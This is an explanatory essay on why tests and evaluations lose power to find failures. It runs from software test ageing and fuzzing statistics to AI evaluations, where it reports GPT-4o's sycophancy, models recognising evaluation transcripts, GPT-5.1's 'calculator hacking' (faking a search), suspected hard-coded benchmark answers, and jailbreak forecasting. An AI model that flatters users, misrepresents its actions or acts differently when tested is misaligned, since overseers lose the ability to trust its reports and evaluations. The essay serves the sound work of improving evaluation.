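# Why failure-finding methods lose power as AI systems improve

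## What does it mean for a test to lose power?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs to see whether it goes wrong. Developers of AI language models do much the same before a release, and usually call it evaluation. In both fields, people build many of their tests from past mistakes. When an input causes a failure, someone records it, and every later version has to handle it correctly. This is good practice, but developers then work on exactly those inputs, so a newer model can pass all of these tests and still make mistakes that nobody has recorded yet.

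Until April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT was known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". It also tended to recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. On April 28, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now answered both questions correctly. Users then asked about "cranberry", which has three r's. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly counted one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports a count of two, and that ChatGPT still advised walking to the car wash. Both outlets raised the suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the answers to the two well-known questions, which nobody outside the company could confirm. If those questions are treated as a test, ChatGPT passed it by OpenAI's account while still miscounting the letters in a similar word.

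### The basic terms

A *failure* is an observed wrong or unwanted behaviour, such as the answer "one" to the cranberry question. A *fault* is the defect that causes it, in this case whatever makes the model bad at counting letters. Meyer makes the same distinction for ordinary programs in *Seven Principles of Software Testing* (2008), and notes that people use "bug" for either. The distinction matters because a developer can make one failure go away without fixing the fault.

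A *test suite* is a fixed collection of inputs, each with a way to judge the output. The *grader*, which software testers call the oracle, is whatever judges the output. It can be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that check other code), a person, or another model. A *benchmark* is a test suite with a published score that people use to compare AI models. Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*.

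Building test suites from past failures is standard practice. Meyer's rule is that any failed execution must become a permanent test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly advises people who build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

### The arithmetic of finding a failure

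The *power* of a suite is the probability that it reveals a given kind of failure if the system has it. Suppose one test triggers that kind of failure with probability $p$, and the grader notices a triggered failure with probability $d$. Both things have to happen, so a single test reveals the failure with probability $pd$ and misses it with probability $1-pd$. If the tests are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-pd)^n$. So:

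$$\text{power} = 1-(1-pd)^n$$

Suppose a suite has 200 tests, the model fails on 2% of such inputs, and the grader notices 90% of the failures. Then $pd$ is 0.018 and the power is about 97%. Now suppose a better model fails in this way on only 0.1% of such inputs, and its wrong answers look more convincing, so the grader notices only half of them. Then $pd$ is 0.0005, and the same 200 tests have a power of about 10%. Most of this loss occurs because failures are rarer. If only $p$ had fallen, the power would be about 16%, and if only $d$ had fallen, about 87%. The testers would need roughly 7,300 tests to get back to 97%.

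Bertolino and Strigini (1996) had already defined the same quantity for conventional programs in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, where they call $d$ "coverage". *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on programs that do several things at once, gives an example with a perfect grader. A bug that appears in one run out of ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs, and a tester needs 44 runs to raise that chance above 99%.

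For an ordinary program, $p$ depends on three conditions, which *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) traces to Voas and Jeffrey. The input has to reach the faulty code, the code has to corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption has to survive as far as the output. Evaluators of a language model generally cannot point to a faulty line, so they estimate $p$ directly, as a frequency. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treated $p$ as a property of each query, measured by how often the bad behaviour appears when the same query is put to the model many times. Many queries had a small chance, under 1%, of producing it. This was true even of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that seemed not to work.

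The formula assumes that every test has the same $p$, which is never quite true. Jones and colleagues use the general version, $1-\prod(1-p_i)$, in which each query has its own probability. For the same average $p$, unequal probabilities can only raise the power, so the more serious problem is the assumption that tests are independent. Two hundred rewordings of the strawberry question are much closer to one test than to two hundred, because a model that has learned the answer will probably get them all right. Anthropic warns that trials can also fail together when they share leftover files or limited memory.

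The formula also doesn't account for graders that reject correct outputs. Bertolino and Strigini set that possibility aside, reasoning that someone will normally notice and fix the problem. In AI evaluation, this can happen late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark before a researcher found several problems, including a grader that penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the evaluation was fixed and the setup around the model was made less restrictive.

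### How power falls

The most welcome reason for a test to lose power is that failures have become rarer. Bertolino and Strigini explain that some faults cause failures more often than others, and testers tend to find and remove the most troublesome ones first, so the remaining faults have a lower $p$ on the same inputs. (A related idea in software testing is called the pesticide paradox.) They recommend switching to inputs that are more likely to trigger the remaining faults.

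But $p$ can also be low because the failures lie outside the tested inputs, in which case a low $p$ is not evidence that the system is reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and users complained that Claude Code was forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff, and its engineers took over a week to find the cause. The fault was in the software around the model rather than the model itself, but the same arithmetic applies, because $p$ was zero in every session that had not been idle for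 more than an hour.

The value of $d$ falls when wrong outputs become harder to recognise. Anyone can check the r's in "cranberry", but checking a page of factual claims is harder, and people sometimes get it wrong. OpenAI compared human checkers with an AI grader that had web access in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with that model. The two agreed on 75% of claims, and where they disagreed, the AI grader tended to catch more errors. But Bertolino and Strigini point out that most automatic graders check conditions that every correct output meets, and some wrong outputs meet those conditions too.

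If nobody grades for a behaviour, $d$ is zero. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations before release had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. None of the evaluations before release tracked sycophancy.

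Tests can also lose power in a way the formula does not show, because behaviour under test can stop representing behaviour in use. This loss looks like a low $p$, but $p$ now has one value in tests and another in real use, and the testers are measuring the value for tests. More tests of the same sort only make that estimate more precise.

This is now a practical worry because models can often tell a test from a real conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort evaluations from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The giveaways were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.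 Spotting a test does not prove that the model behaves differently in one, but testers can no longer assume that it behaves the same.

### Finding failures and ranking models

People also use test suites to learn which of two models fails less often, and a suite that is good at finding failures can be bad at this. Suppose model A fails on 2% of inputs and model B on 1%, and the grader is perfect. A suite of 200 tests has a 98% chance of revealing at least one failure of A and an 87% chance of revealing at least one failure of B. But on average, it will find only four failures of A and two of B, so A will tie with B or beat it by luck in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

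A test suite made of old failures is also poor at predicting which failures will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested this with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with a new model, scores on the set predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is about chance. Their own method predicted it 92% of the time. It samples recent real conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply.

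Those percentages come from nine categories of content over a few releases, so they rest on a few dozen comparisons at most, and the researchers were testing a method they had invented. Still, a gap that large is hard to dismiss, and there are good reasons to expect one. Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them are a skewed sample of what users ask. They may also make any new model look improved. If a model fails a prompt one time in ten, and the prompt is added to the suite because of that one failure, the same unchanged model will pass it nine times in ten on a rerun.

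A method can find a failure and still give a poor estimate of how often it occurs. Williams and colleagues report that simulated conversations would have exposed "calculator hacking" before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. But for GPT-5.4, the same method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

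### What a clean result means

When a test suite finds no failures, either the system is good or the test is weak, and you can't tell which from the result alone. In an example from Bertolino and Strigini, 200 of 10,000 programs have no faults, and a faulty program has only a 5% chance of passing a series of tests. All 200 fault-free programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passed therefore has a 200 in 690, or 29%, chance of being free of faults, though someone who considered only the strength of the tests might have said 95%.

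The same reasoning applies to the two suites from the earlier calculation. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is free of some kind of failure. A clean run with 97% power should raise that belief from 50% to about 97%, while a clean run with 10% power should raise it only to about 52%. The first run is decent evidence that the failure is absent, and the second is very weak evidence. Meyer quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, which is right as a point of logic but doesn't distinguish between these two runs.

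We can't usually expect a language model to be completely free of a kind of failure, so the useful question is how often the failure could still be happening. After 200 tests with no detected failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that $pd$ is at most about 1.5%. That means a failure rate of at most about 1.5% if the grader is perfect, or 3% if it detects only half of all failures. Neither rate is reassuring given how heavily people use these systems. Jones and colleagues put evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models at billions of queries a day. A suite of 200 would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries, yet that failure would happen about 10,000 times in every billion. Larger samples help, but they can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations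 would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula, the chance of detecting it is about 10% even with a perfect grader, no better than with the weak suite above.

OpenAI now attaches a warning of this kind to its own results. Its alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In discussing the limits of these tests, OpenAI writes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

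A test can still be useful after models stop failing it. It may have served its purpose. Meyer even writes that a passed test is relevant to quality only if it failed before, because then it shows that somebody removed a failure. The test can also help prevent a relapse. Anthropic recommends that tasks that once measured whether an agent could do something at all "graduate" into a regression suite, which developers run continuously to catch any backsliding. The pass rate should be near 100%. Such a suite can't measure further improvement, a condition that benchmark makers call saturation.

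OpenAI's standard set of requests for disallowed content reached that point by August 2025. Recent models scored almost perfectly on it, and OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it would soon stop publishing the results and report a harder set instead. According to the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, OpenAI built the harder set around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", so the replacement is another collection of known mistakes. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported forecasts from simulated deployment alongside the results on challenging prompts.

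## Do software test suites wear out?

The pesticide paradox comes from the second edition (1990) of *Software Testing Techniques*, a textbook by the software engineer Boris Beizer. The GitHub user textarcana (2011) reproduces the key passage in *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*. Beizer's first law is that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". He concludes from this that test suites wear out. Farmers who spray the same pesticide every year have a similar problem, because the insects that survive are the ones it doesn't kill.

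Beizer's explanation of the corollary is that programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to avoid making the same kind again, so tests aimed at that kind have less to find. Suppose a team's tests keep catching loops that run one step too far. The programmers learn to check their loops, and the tests stop failing. The programmers may still handle time zones as badly as ever, but loop tests won't reveal that. Beizer adds that a suite wears out faster when the feedback is better and the programmers are more responsive, so on his account wear is partly a sign that the testing worked.

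Beizer grants that software gets better as developers remove bugs. But under his second law, software and its bugs grow more complex until the software reaches the limit of what people can manage. Once developers have removed the old bugs, they build something harder, so new bugs keep appearing. Beizer alludes to horror stories about firms that test hard, ship release 3.4 as their best-tested product ever, and then find that it fails worse than any earlier release. He advises teams to keep statistics on bugs, sorted by kind, because without them they can't know how worn their test suite is.

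Testers now learn a simpler version of Beizer's account. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of an international exam for software testers, lists "Tests wear out" as one of its seven principles and cites Beizer for it. According to the syllabus, the same tests become less effective at detecting new defects as people repeat them. Repetition alone can't be the cause, because a test run a thousand times on an unchanged program will normally give the same result each time. In Beizer's account, suites wear out because people respond to them.

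### Test ageing at Ericsson

Beizer was arguing from experience, and few people have since measured how tests age. Feldt (2013) did so in *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?*, using the test logs of a system at Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. The system had more than a million lines of code, mostly Java, and 5,774 system tests, which check the behaviour of the whole system rather than its parts.

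Feldt took two samples, with 1,620 tests and 515,941 runs in all. The main sample had 1,040 tests from the three largest groups of tests on the main line of development, with 421,240 runs. For the validation sample, he chose another branch of the system and three groups of tests at random, which gave him 580 tests and 94,701 runs.

He defined a test's age as the time since its creation, and lined the tests up by age instead of by calendar date. Day 100 is the hundredth day in the life of each test, whenever that fell. The failure rate at a given age is then the number of tests that failed at that age, divided by the number that ran at that age. These are the averages for each year of a test's life:

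| Age of test | Failure rate, main sample | Failure rate, validation sample |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| Second year | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Third year | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Fourth year | 0.3% | 0.1% |

At the rates in the main sample, a test that runs every night would fail on about 40 nights in its first year and about one night in its fourth. Ericsson kept running the old tests anyway. Only 6.4% of the main sample and 1.0% of the validation sample were dead, which Feldt defined as not having run in the last 90 days of the data.

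Feldt also fitted curves to the daily rates and estimated a half-life, the time a test takes to lose half of its initial failure rate. He got 373 days for the main sample and 161 days for the validation sample. Both estimates are rough, and the yearly averages are safer to rely on. An exponential curve fitted the data poorly, so he used quadratic curves. A test that loses half its failure rate in 373 days therefore won't necessarily lose half of the rest in the next 373. The equation he gives for the validation sample takes about 280 days to fall to half its value at day zero, rather than 161, so he may have measured from a later starting point.

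A drop of more than thirtyfold in both samples is too large to dismiss as noise, but its cause is less certain. Feldt studied one system at one company. He inferred each test's creation date from its first recorded run, and the database may have lost some early records when Ericsson moved it between systems. If so, some old tests would look newer than they were, which would probably make the decline seem smaller than it was. He also did not trace failures to faults, and one unfixed fault can make the same test fail night after night. The failure rate therefore depends both on how often faults appear and on how long they remain.

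The validation sample also covers too short a period, about seven months from October 2011 to May 2012, so Feldt could not follow any test from its first year to its fourth. The four rates come from comparing tests of different ages over those same months. The oldest tests may cover features that had become stable long before, or that never caused many problems. The main sample covers 31 months, which is still short of four years.

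Newer tests also ran less often than older ones, and Feldt suggests they may not yet have been part of the nightly runs. If developers ran them mostly while still building the feature being tested, we would expect many failures.

### What a failing test reveals

Data from other companies and projects support one part of this picture, that most tests hardly ever fail. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) analysed a month of results from the system that tests most of Google's code, covering 5.56 million "test targets", each of which can be a single test or a collection of tests. Of these targets, 91.3% passed at least once and never failed, and only 2.07% both passed and failed. Many of those 2.07% were flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code, for instance because a server is slow to respond. Without the flaky ones, 1.23% of targets had detected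 a developer breaking something or fixing it.

This is weaker evidence for wear than it might seem. Memon and colleagues do not report how old the tests were, and a new test of code that nobody is changing would fail as rarely as an old one. Many targets had little chance to fail in a single month. Half of the targets depended on code that developers had changed fewer than 14 times, and those more than ten dependency steps away from a change hardly ever broke.

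A failing test doesn't always reveal a bug. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017), in *Measuring the Cost of Regression Testing in Practice*, examined 61 open-source Java projects that ran their tests automatically after each set of changes. They looked for cases in which the suite passed, failed once and then passed again, and reran each failed version three times. Of the 935 failures they could rerun, 120 (12.8%) gave inconsistent results, so they counted these as flaky. They classified the other 815 by what the developers had changed to make the suite pass again. A change to the program suggests that the test had found a bug, and a change to the test suggests that the test was wrong or out of date.

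By this method, 74.1% of the consistent failures revealed real bugs and 25.9% came from faulty or outdated tests. In one outdated test, the code looked up a user by an email address in capitals, while the database stored it in lower case. The lookup worked until someone ran the test on a different database, which was case-sensitive.

The split is approximate. Developers changed only the program in 58.7% of cases, only the tests in 19.3%, and both in 22.0%. Labuschagne and colleagues divided the last group in proportion to the lines changed, about 70 to 30, so the share of real bugs could be from about 59% to 81%. The figure for flaky tests is a minimum, because the researchers counted a failure as consistent if all three reruns passed, even though the original run had failed.

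*T-Evos*, by Chen, Chen and Wang, reports a much higher share of flaky failures. They ran the tests of 12 Java projects on 8,093 successive versions of the code and recorded 19,862 failures, of which 56% were flaky. This share isn't really comparable with the earlier figure, because they counted the same test again for every version on which it failed, and two of the 12 projects produced more than three quarters of the flaky failures. They also called a failure flaky if the test had not run any of the code that had just changed, so their count may include real failures caused by a changed settings file.

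Their other counts are more relevant to Feldt's, which was a count of raw failures. The 8,684 failures that were not flaky came from 821 separate episodes, in which a test began to fail and kept failing until someone fixed the problem, so the raw count was about ten times the number of episodes. Only 332 different tests produced all of these failures. In jsoup, a program that reads web pages, one set of tests for a core feature failed several times, and the developers fixed the problem in different places and for different reasons each time. Those tests had not worn out, because they covered important code that kept changing.

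### Better software or weaker tests?

Feldt concludes that tests become less likely to identify failures as they age. He suggests this is because developers have had more time to harden the system against older tests, which would mean the decline comes from better software. Beizer's explanation also allows for better software, but adds that the suite can no longer detect the bugs that remain.

When a test suite catches fewer faults over time, the test log doesn't show whether developers are introducing fewer faults or the suite is catching a smaller share of them. Suppose developers introduce 100 faults in a program's first year and the suite catches 50, but in the fourth year it catches only five. If developers now introduce just 10 faults a year, the suite still catches half and five escape. If they still introduce 100, the suite catches 5% and 95 escape. The log would look the same in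 both cases. Similarly, when an AI model fails fewer of the prompts on which its predecessors failed, the record doesn't show whether the model has fewer failures overall or those prompts now reveal a smaller share of them.

A count of the faults that the suite missed would settle the matter, but neither Feldt nor the researchers who studied Google and the Java projects made one. User reports would give a partial count. Testers can also plant faults and see how many the suite catches, as in mutation analysis.

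Tests may also seem to wear out because people often write them just after finding a bug. Such a test fails at first, passes once someone fixes the bug, and may never fail again. Its failure rate falls steeply even if the rest of the program is no better and the test is no weaker. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in fastjson, a program for processing data. Of 233 changes that introduced a test failure, 146 had added new test files, which were named after a bug report or contained its number. Ericsson's tests may have come about differently, since Feldt's contacts thought people had written them in large batches. Still, in any suite made of past failures, some of the apparent ageing will come from how people chose the tests.

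Counts for a whole suite are even harder to interpret. Ruohonen and Tiwari (2025), in *Empirical Derivations from an Evolving Test Suite*, followed the tests of NetBSD, an operating system, from 2011 to 2025. The suite grew to more than 11,000 tests, while the number of failing tests stayed broadly stable apart from some bad spells. The average test therefore failed less often, which could be a sign of ageing, but Ruohonen and Tiwari do not separate old tests from new ones. NetBSD's developers also mark some failures as expected, including those caused by long-standing bugs, and leave them out of the main count, so the suite detects many more bugs than that count suggests. In one run from January 2025, two tests failed and another 87 failed as expected.

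The best clue to what wears out comes from fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Developers write a harness, a small piece of code that passes each input to the software in the right form. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) studied 342 projects on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing platform. After an initial burst, the number of bugs per changed line of code stayed about the same, though the researchers had expected harnesses to find fewer bugs if nobody updated them as the software changed.

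Unlike an old test, an old harness keeps receiving new inputs. If mature software were running out of bugs, fuzzing should have found fewer of them too. This makes it more likely that fixed inputs wear out while bugs remain. The comparison is loose because the projects differ from Ericsson's, and Görz and colleagues measured bugs per changed line, counting only those that fuzzing found, while Feldt measured failures per run. But Görz and colleagues also observed that updating a harness raised the rate at which it found bugs, as Beizer would have predicted.

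Görz and colleagues also found tests that had lost power for a reason Beizer does not discuss. Fuzzing of Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was ineffective for about a year, until early 2024. A component it depended on had stopped building, so some of the fuzzing no longer worked. The rest carried on, and the problem was easy to miss. Anyone who looked only at the number of new bugs could have mistaken the broken fuzzing for an improvement in Curl.

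### Why keep tests that never fail?

Some testers object that the "pesticide paradox" isn't a paradox. Developers fix the bugs that a test reveals, so the test should pass afterwards. Repeating a test also doesn't create new bugs, whereas spraying a field can breed resistant insects. This is a fair criticism of the name and of the simplified version that testers learn, but it doesn't address Beizer's warning about the bugs that the old tests could never find.

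The objection also doesn't rule out using old tests for regression testing, where they can catch a returning fault or a new one that breaks the same behaviour. ISTQB makes an exception for regression testing, noting that repeating the same tests can be beneficial. An earlier wording, in ASTQB's *ISTQB Foundation Level*, described the benefit of the pesticide paradox in automated regression testing as "the relatively low number of regression defects". Unlike the newer wording, this implies that there are few regressions because few were detected, which a test log can't establish.

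Rare catches add up over a large suite. Suppose each old test has a 1% chance per year of catching a fault that has returned. Most will catch nothing for decades, but a suite of 1,000 will catch about ten faults a year. Similarly, only 1.23% of Google's test targets detected a breakage or a fix, but that was more than 68,000 targets in one month. Labuschagne and colleagues found that even when a suite failed, only 0.38% of its individual test runs failed. Developers could have skipped more than 99% of the runs without missing a fault that the suite caught, but only if they had known in advance which ones to skip.

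Researchers don't know whether test suites wear out, so the practical question is how often to run old tests. Memon and colleagues wanted Google to reduce how often it ran the tests that almost never fail, and to use the savings to provide faster feedback. Labuschagne and colleagues describe a similar tool, THEO, which weighs the cost of running each test against the cost of skipping it. On past data from Microsoft projects, THEO could have skipped 35% to 50% of the tests while letting 0.2% to 13% of defects escape, so the skipped tests ranged from nearly useless to catching about one defect in eight.

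All of this assumes that the old test checks for the right answer. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines "fault-enforcing" tests, which a language model writes for a program that already contains a fault and which treat the faulty behaviour as correct. Such a test can pass for years while the fault remains, and it fails if someone fixes the fault. The researchers follow each test through later versions of the program to see whether it ever catches the fault. They also let these tests accumulate, because a project that keeps accepting them can end up with several hidden faults at once.

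## Why does each further failure cost more to find?

When a test suite no longer finds failures, developers can find more by generating new tests. But once they have fixed the common failures, only rare ones remain, and each tends to take more tests to find than the last. The increase depends on how widely the failure rates vary.

### Rates spread over powers of ten

Let $r$ be the rate of one kind of failure, meaning the chance that a single random test reveals it (the $pd$ of the power formula). 1,000 tests will almost certainly find a kind of failure with a rate of 1 in 100. They have a 63% chance of finding one with a rate of 1 in 1,000, about a 10% chance at 1 in 10,000, and a 1% chance at 1 in 100,000. So $n$ tests find most kinds of failure with rates above $1/n$, and few with rates far below it.

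Now suppose that every power of ten contains the same number of kinds, $K$. There are $K$ kinds with rates between 1 in 10 and 1, another $K$ between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and so on down. Each kind has a chance of $1-(1-r)^n$ of turning up, and adding up these chances gives the average number of kinds that $n$ tests find:

$$\frac{K}{\ln 10}\int_0^1\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}\,dr=\frac{K}{\ln 10}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)\approx K(\log_{10}n+0.25)$$

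Running ten times as many tests therefore finds only $K$ more kinds of failure. If $K$ is 10, then 1,000 tests find 32.5 kinds on average, 10,000 find 42.5 and 100,000 find 52.5. The first 32.5 kinds take about 31 tests each, the next ten take 900 each, and the ten after that take 9,000 each.

Although new kinds of failure become harder to find, the ones that remain are rare. If developers fix everything they find, the combined rate of the remaining kinds is about $K/(2.3n)$ after $n$ tests. With $K=10$, that is 0.43% after 1,000 tests and 0.043% after 10,000. Running ten times as many tests finds only ten more kinds, but once those are fixed, the system fails a tenth as often. That may justify the extra testing if all failures are about equally bad, but it helps little if the testers are looking for a single failure that must never happen.

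### What fuzzing experiments found

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found the same pattern in real programs. They used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. A tester with twice as many machines could find the same bugs twice as fast, but had to multiply the number of machines, perhaps doubling it, for each new bug found in the same time.

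One set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker could use). Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the machines added only a few more vulnerabilities, about the same number each time.

Böhme and Falk calculated the results for 512 machines by dividing the times in their existing results, so a bug that turned up after six hours on one machine counts as a bug that 512 machines would find after 42 seconds. This method guarantees the result about known bugs. The result about new bugs is empirical, but it shows only that the longer a fuzzer runs, the longer it takes to find something new.

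Real machines would probably do worse because sharing what they find takes time. In a small trial, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers in parallel and measured how much of the program's code they reached. When the fuzzers did not share useful inputs, they scaled little better than fuzzers that do not learn from earlier inputs.

The evidence about bugs is also weaker than the total of almost 300 programs suggests. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so Böhme and Falk mostly counted how many programs crashed, rather than how many bugs each one contained. Many of their other measurements are of code coverage, the amount of code that the inputs reach. Coverage sometimes grew more slowly than their law predicts. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code than eight did, by one measure.

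To explain the law, Böhme and Falk simulated a fuzzer looking for 1,000 kinds of behaviour, with rates spread evenly over powers of two. The derivation above uses the same assumption, and the simulation gave the same result. They note that the law fails if all kinds are equally likely, because the fuzzer then finds most of them at around the same time.

They also give an example in which 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs and 2.5 million machines find five more. Under the law, finding the next five would take 250 million machines. (They put the chance of finding another bug with 5 million machines at about 15%, but five bugs per hundredfold increase works out at about 0.75 bugs per doubling.)

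Failure rates in ordinary use vary just as widely. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often individual faults in nine products caused failures. In each product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. No more than about 2.5% would each cause one at least once every five years.

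Adams's rates were spread unevenly, with more faults at the rare end. With rates like these, a tenfold increase in testing finds more new faults than the previous tenfold increase did, but usually not ten times as many. The testing needed per new fault still rises, but more slowly than in Böhme and Falk's law.

### Judging what remains

If $n$ independent tests find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the "rule of three". For 200 tests, the bound is 1.5%. The rule works because, if the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests with no failures.

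The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower. It applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use and the grader catches every failure.

Before testing their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They treated that rate as the lowest they could detect. By the rule of three, ruling it out takes about 100,000 conversations in which the behaviour never appears.

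Once testers have found some failures, they can use the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests reveal 12 kinds of failure, four of them only once, the estimate is 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%. The idea is that if many kinds have appeared only once, others probably just missed appearing. With evenly spread rates and $K=10$, testers should expect to see about four kinds exactly once however many tests they run, so the estimate falls in proportion to $1/n$, as the remaining failure rate did above.

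Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this estimate into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many species they have missed. The estimate alone doesn't help someone who has found no failures, because it puts the chance of finding one at zero. Böhme therefore counts every distinct behaviour of the program as a species, such as each path through the code. A first failure would be a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance of seeing a failure. He tried the estimate on six programs, using AFL for a total of 8.2 months, and found it reasonably accurate. This was somewhat surprising, because AFL builds on inputs that have already reached new code instead of sampling at random.

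*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) points out that such guarantees cover only the failures that the grader can recognise. A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss an input that gives an attacker extra privileges without crashing the program. Applying the estimate to language models raises another problem, because someone has to decide when two bad answers count as the same kind.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

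The rule of three gives a worst case for rare failures, which may be much too pessimistic. Jones and colleagues instead tried to predict rare failures from each query's probability $p$ of producing a bad answer.

They estimate $p$ for every query in a small test set and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They extend the line through these points if it is roughly straight. With 1,000 test queries, the top score is roughly that of the riskiest query in 1,000, and the extended line predicts the score of the riskiest query in 100,000. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in queries raises the top score by the same amount.

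Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. Those misses matter less because the probabilities were mostly tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

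For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, their forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

None of this tests the method at the scale of a real deployment. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets, while going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. The test queries and simulated deployment queries also came from the same source, since one model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instruction.

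The method did much worse in a later test on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

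Schwarzer and Niekum show how the forecast can fail. If the riskiest prompts belong to a rare kind that the test set lacks, the line describes only the common kinds, and extending it doesn't predict the risk from the rare ones. Prompts that one model writes from one instruction are likely to be more alike than prompts from many different users, which may be why the original results looked better. The failure on toxic prompts doesn't make the method useless, but it is a serious reason not to rely on a reassuring forecast.

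One remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of about three. But the training can also make the model more likely to fail. When a model that was supposed to keep a password secret was trained without the usual safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

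Other researchers make rare failures more common during the test and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts for less, according to how much less likely the original model was to give it.

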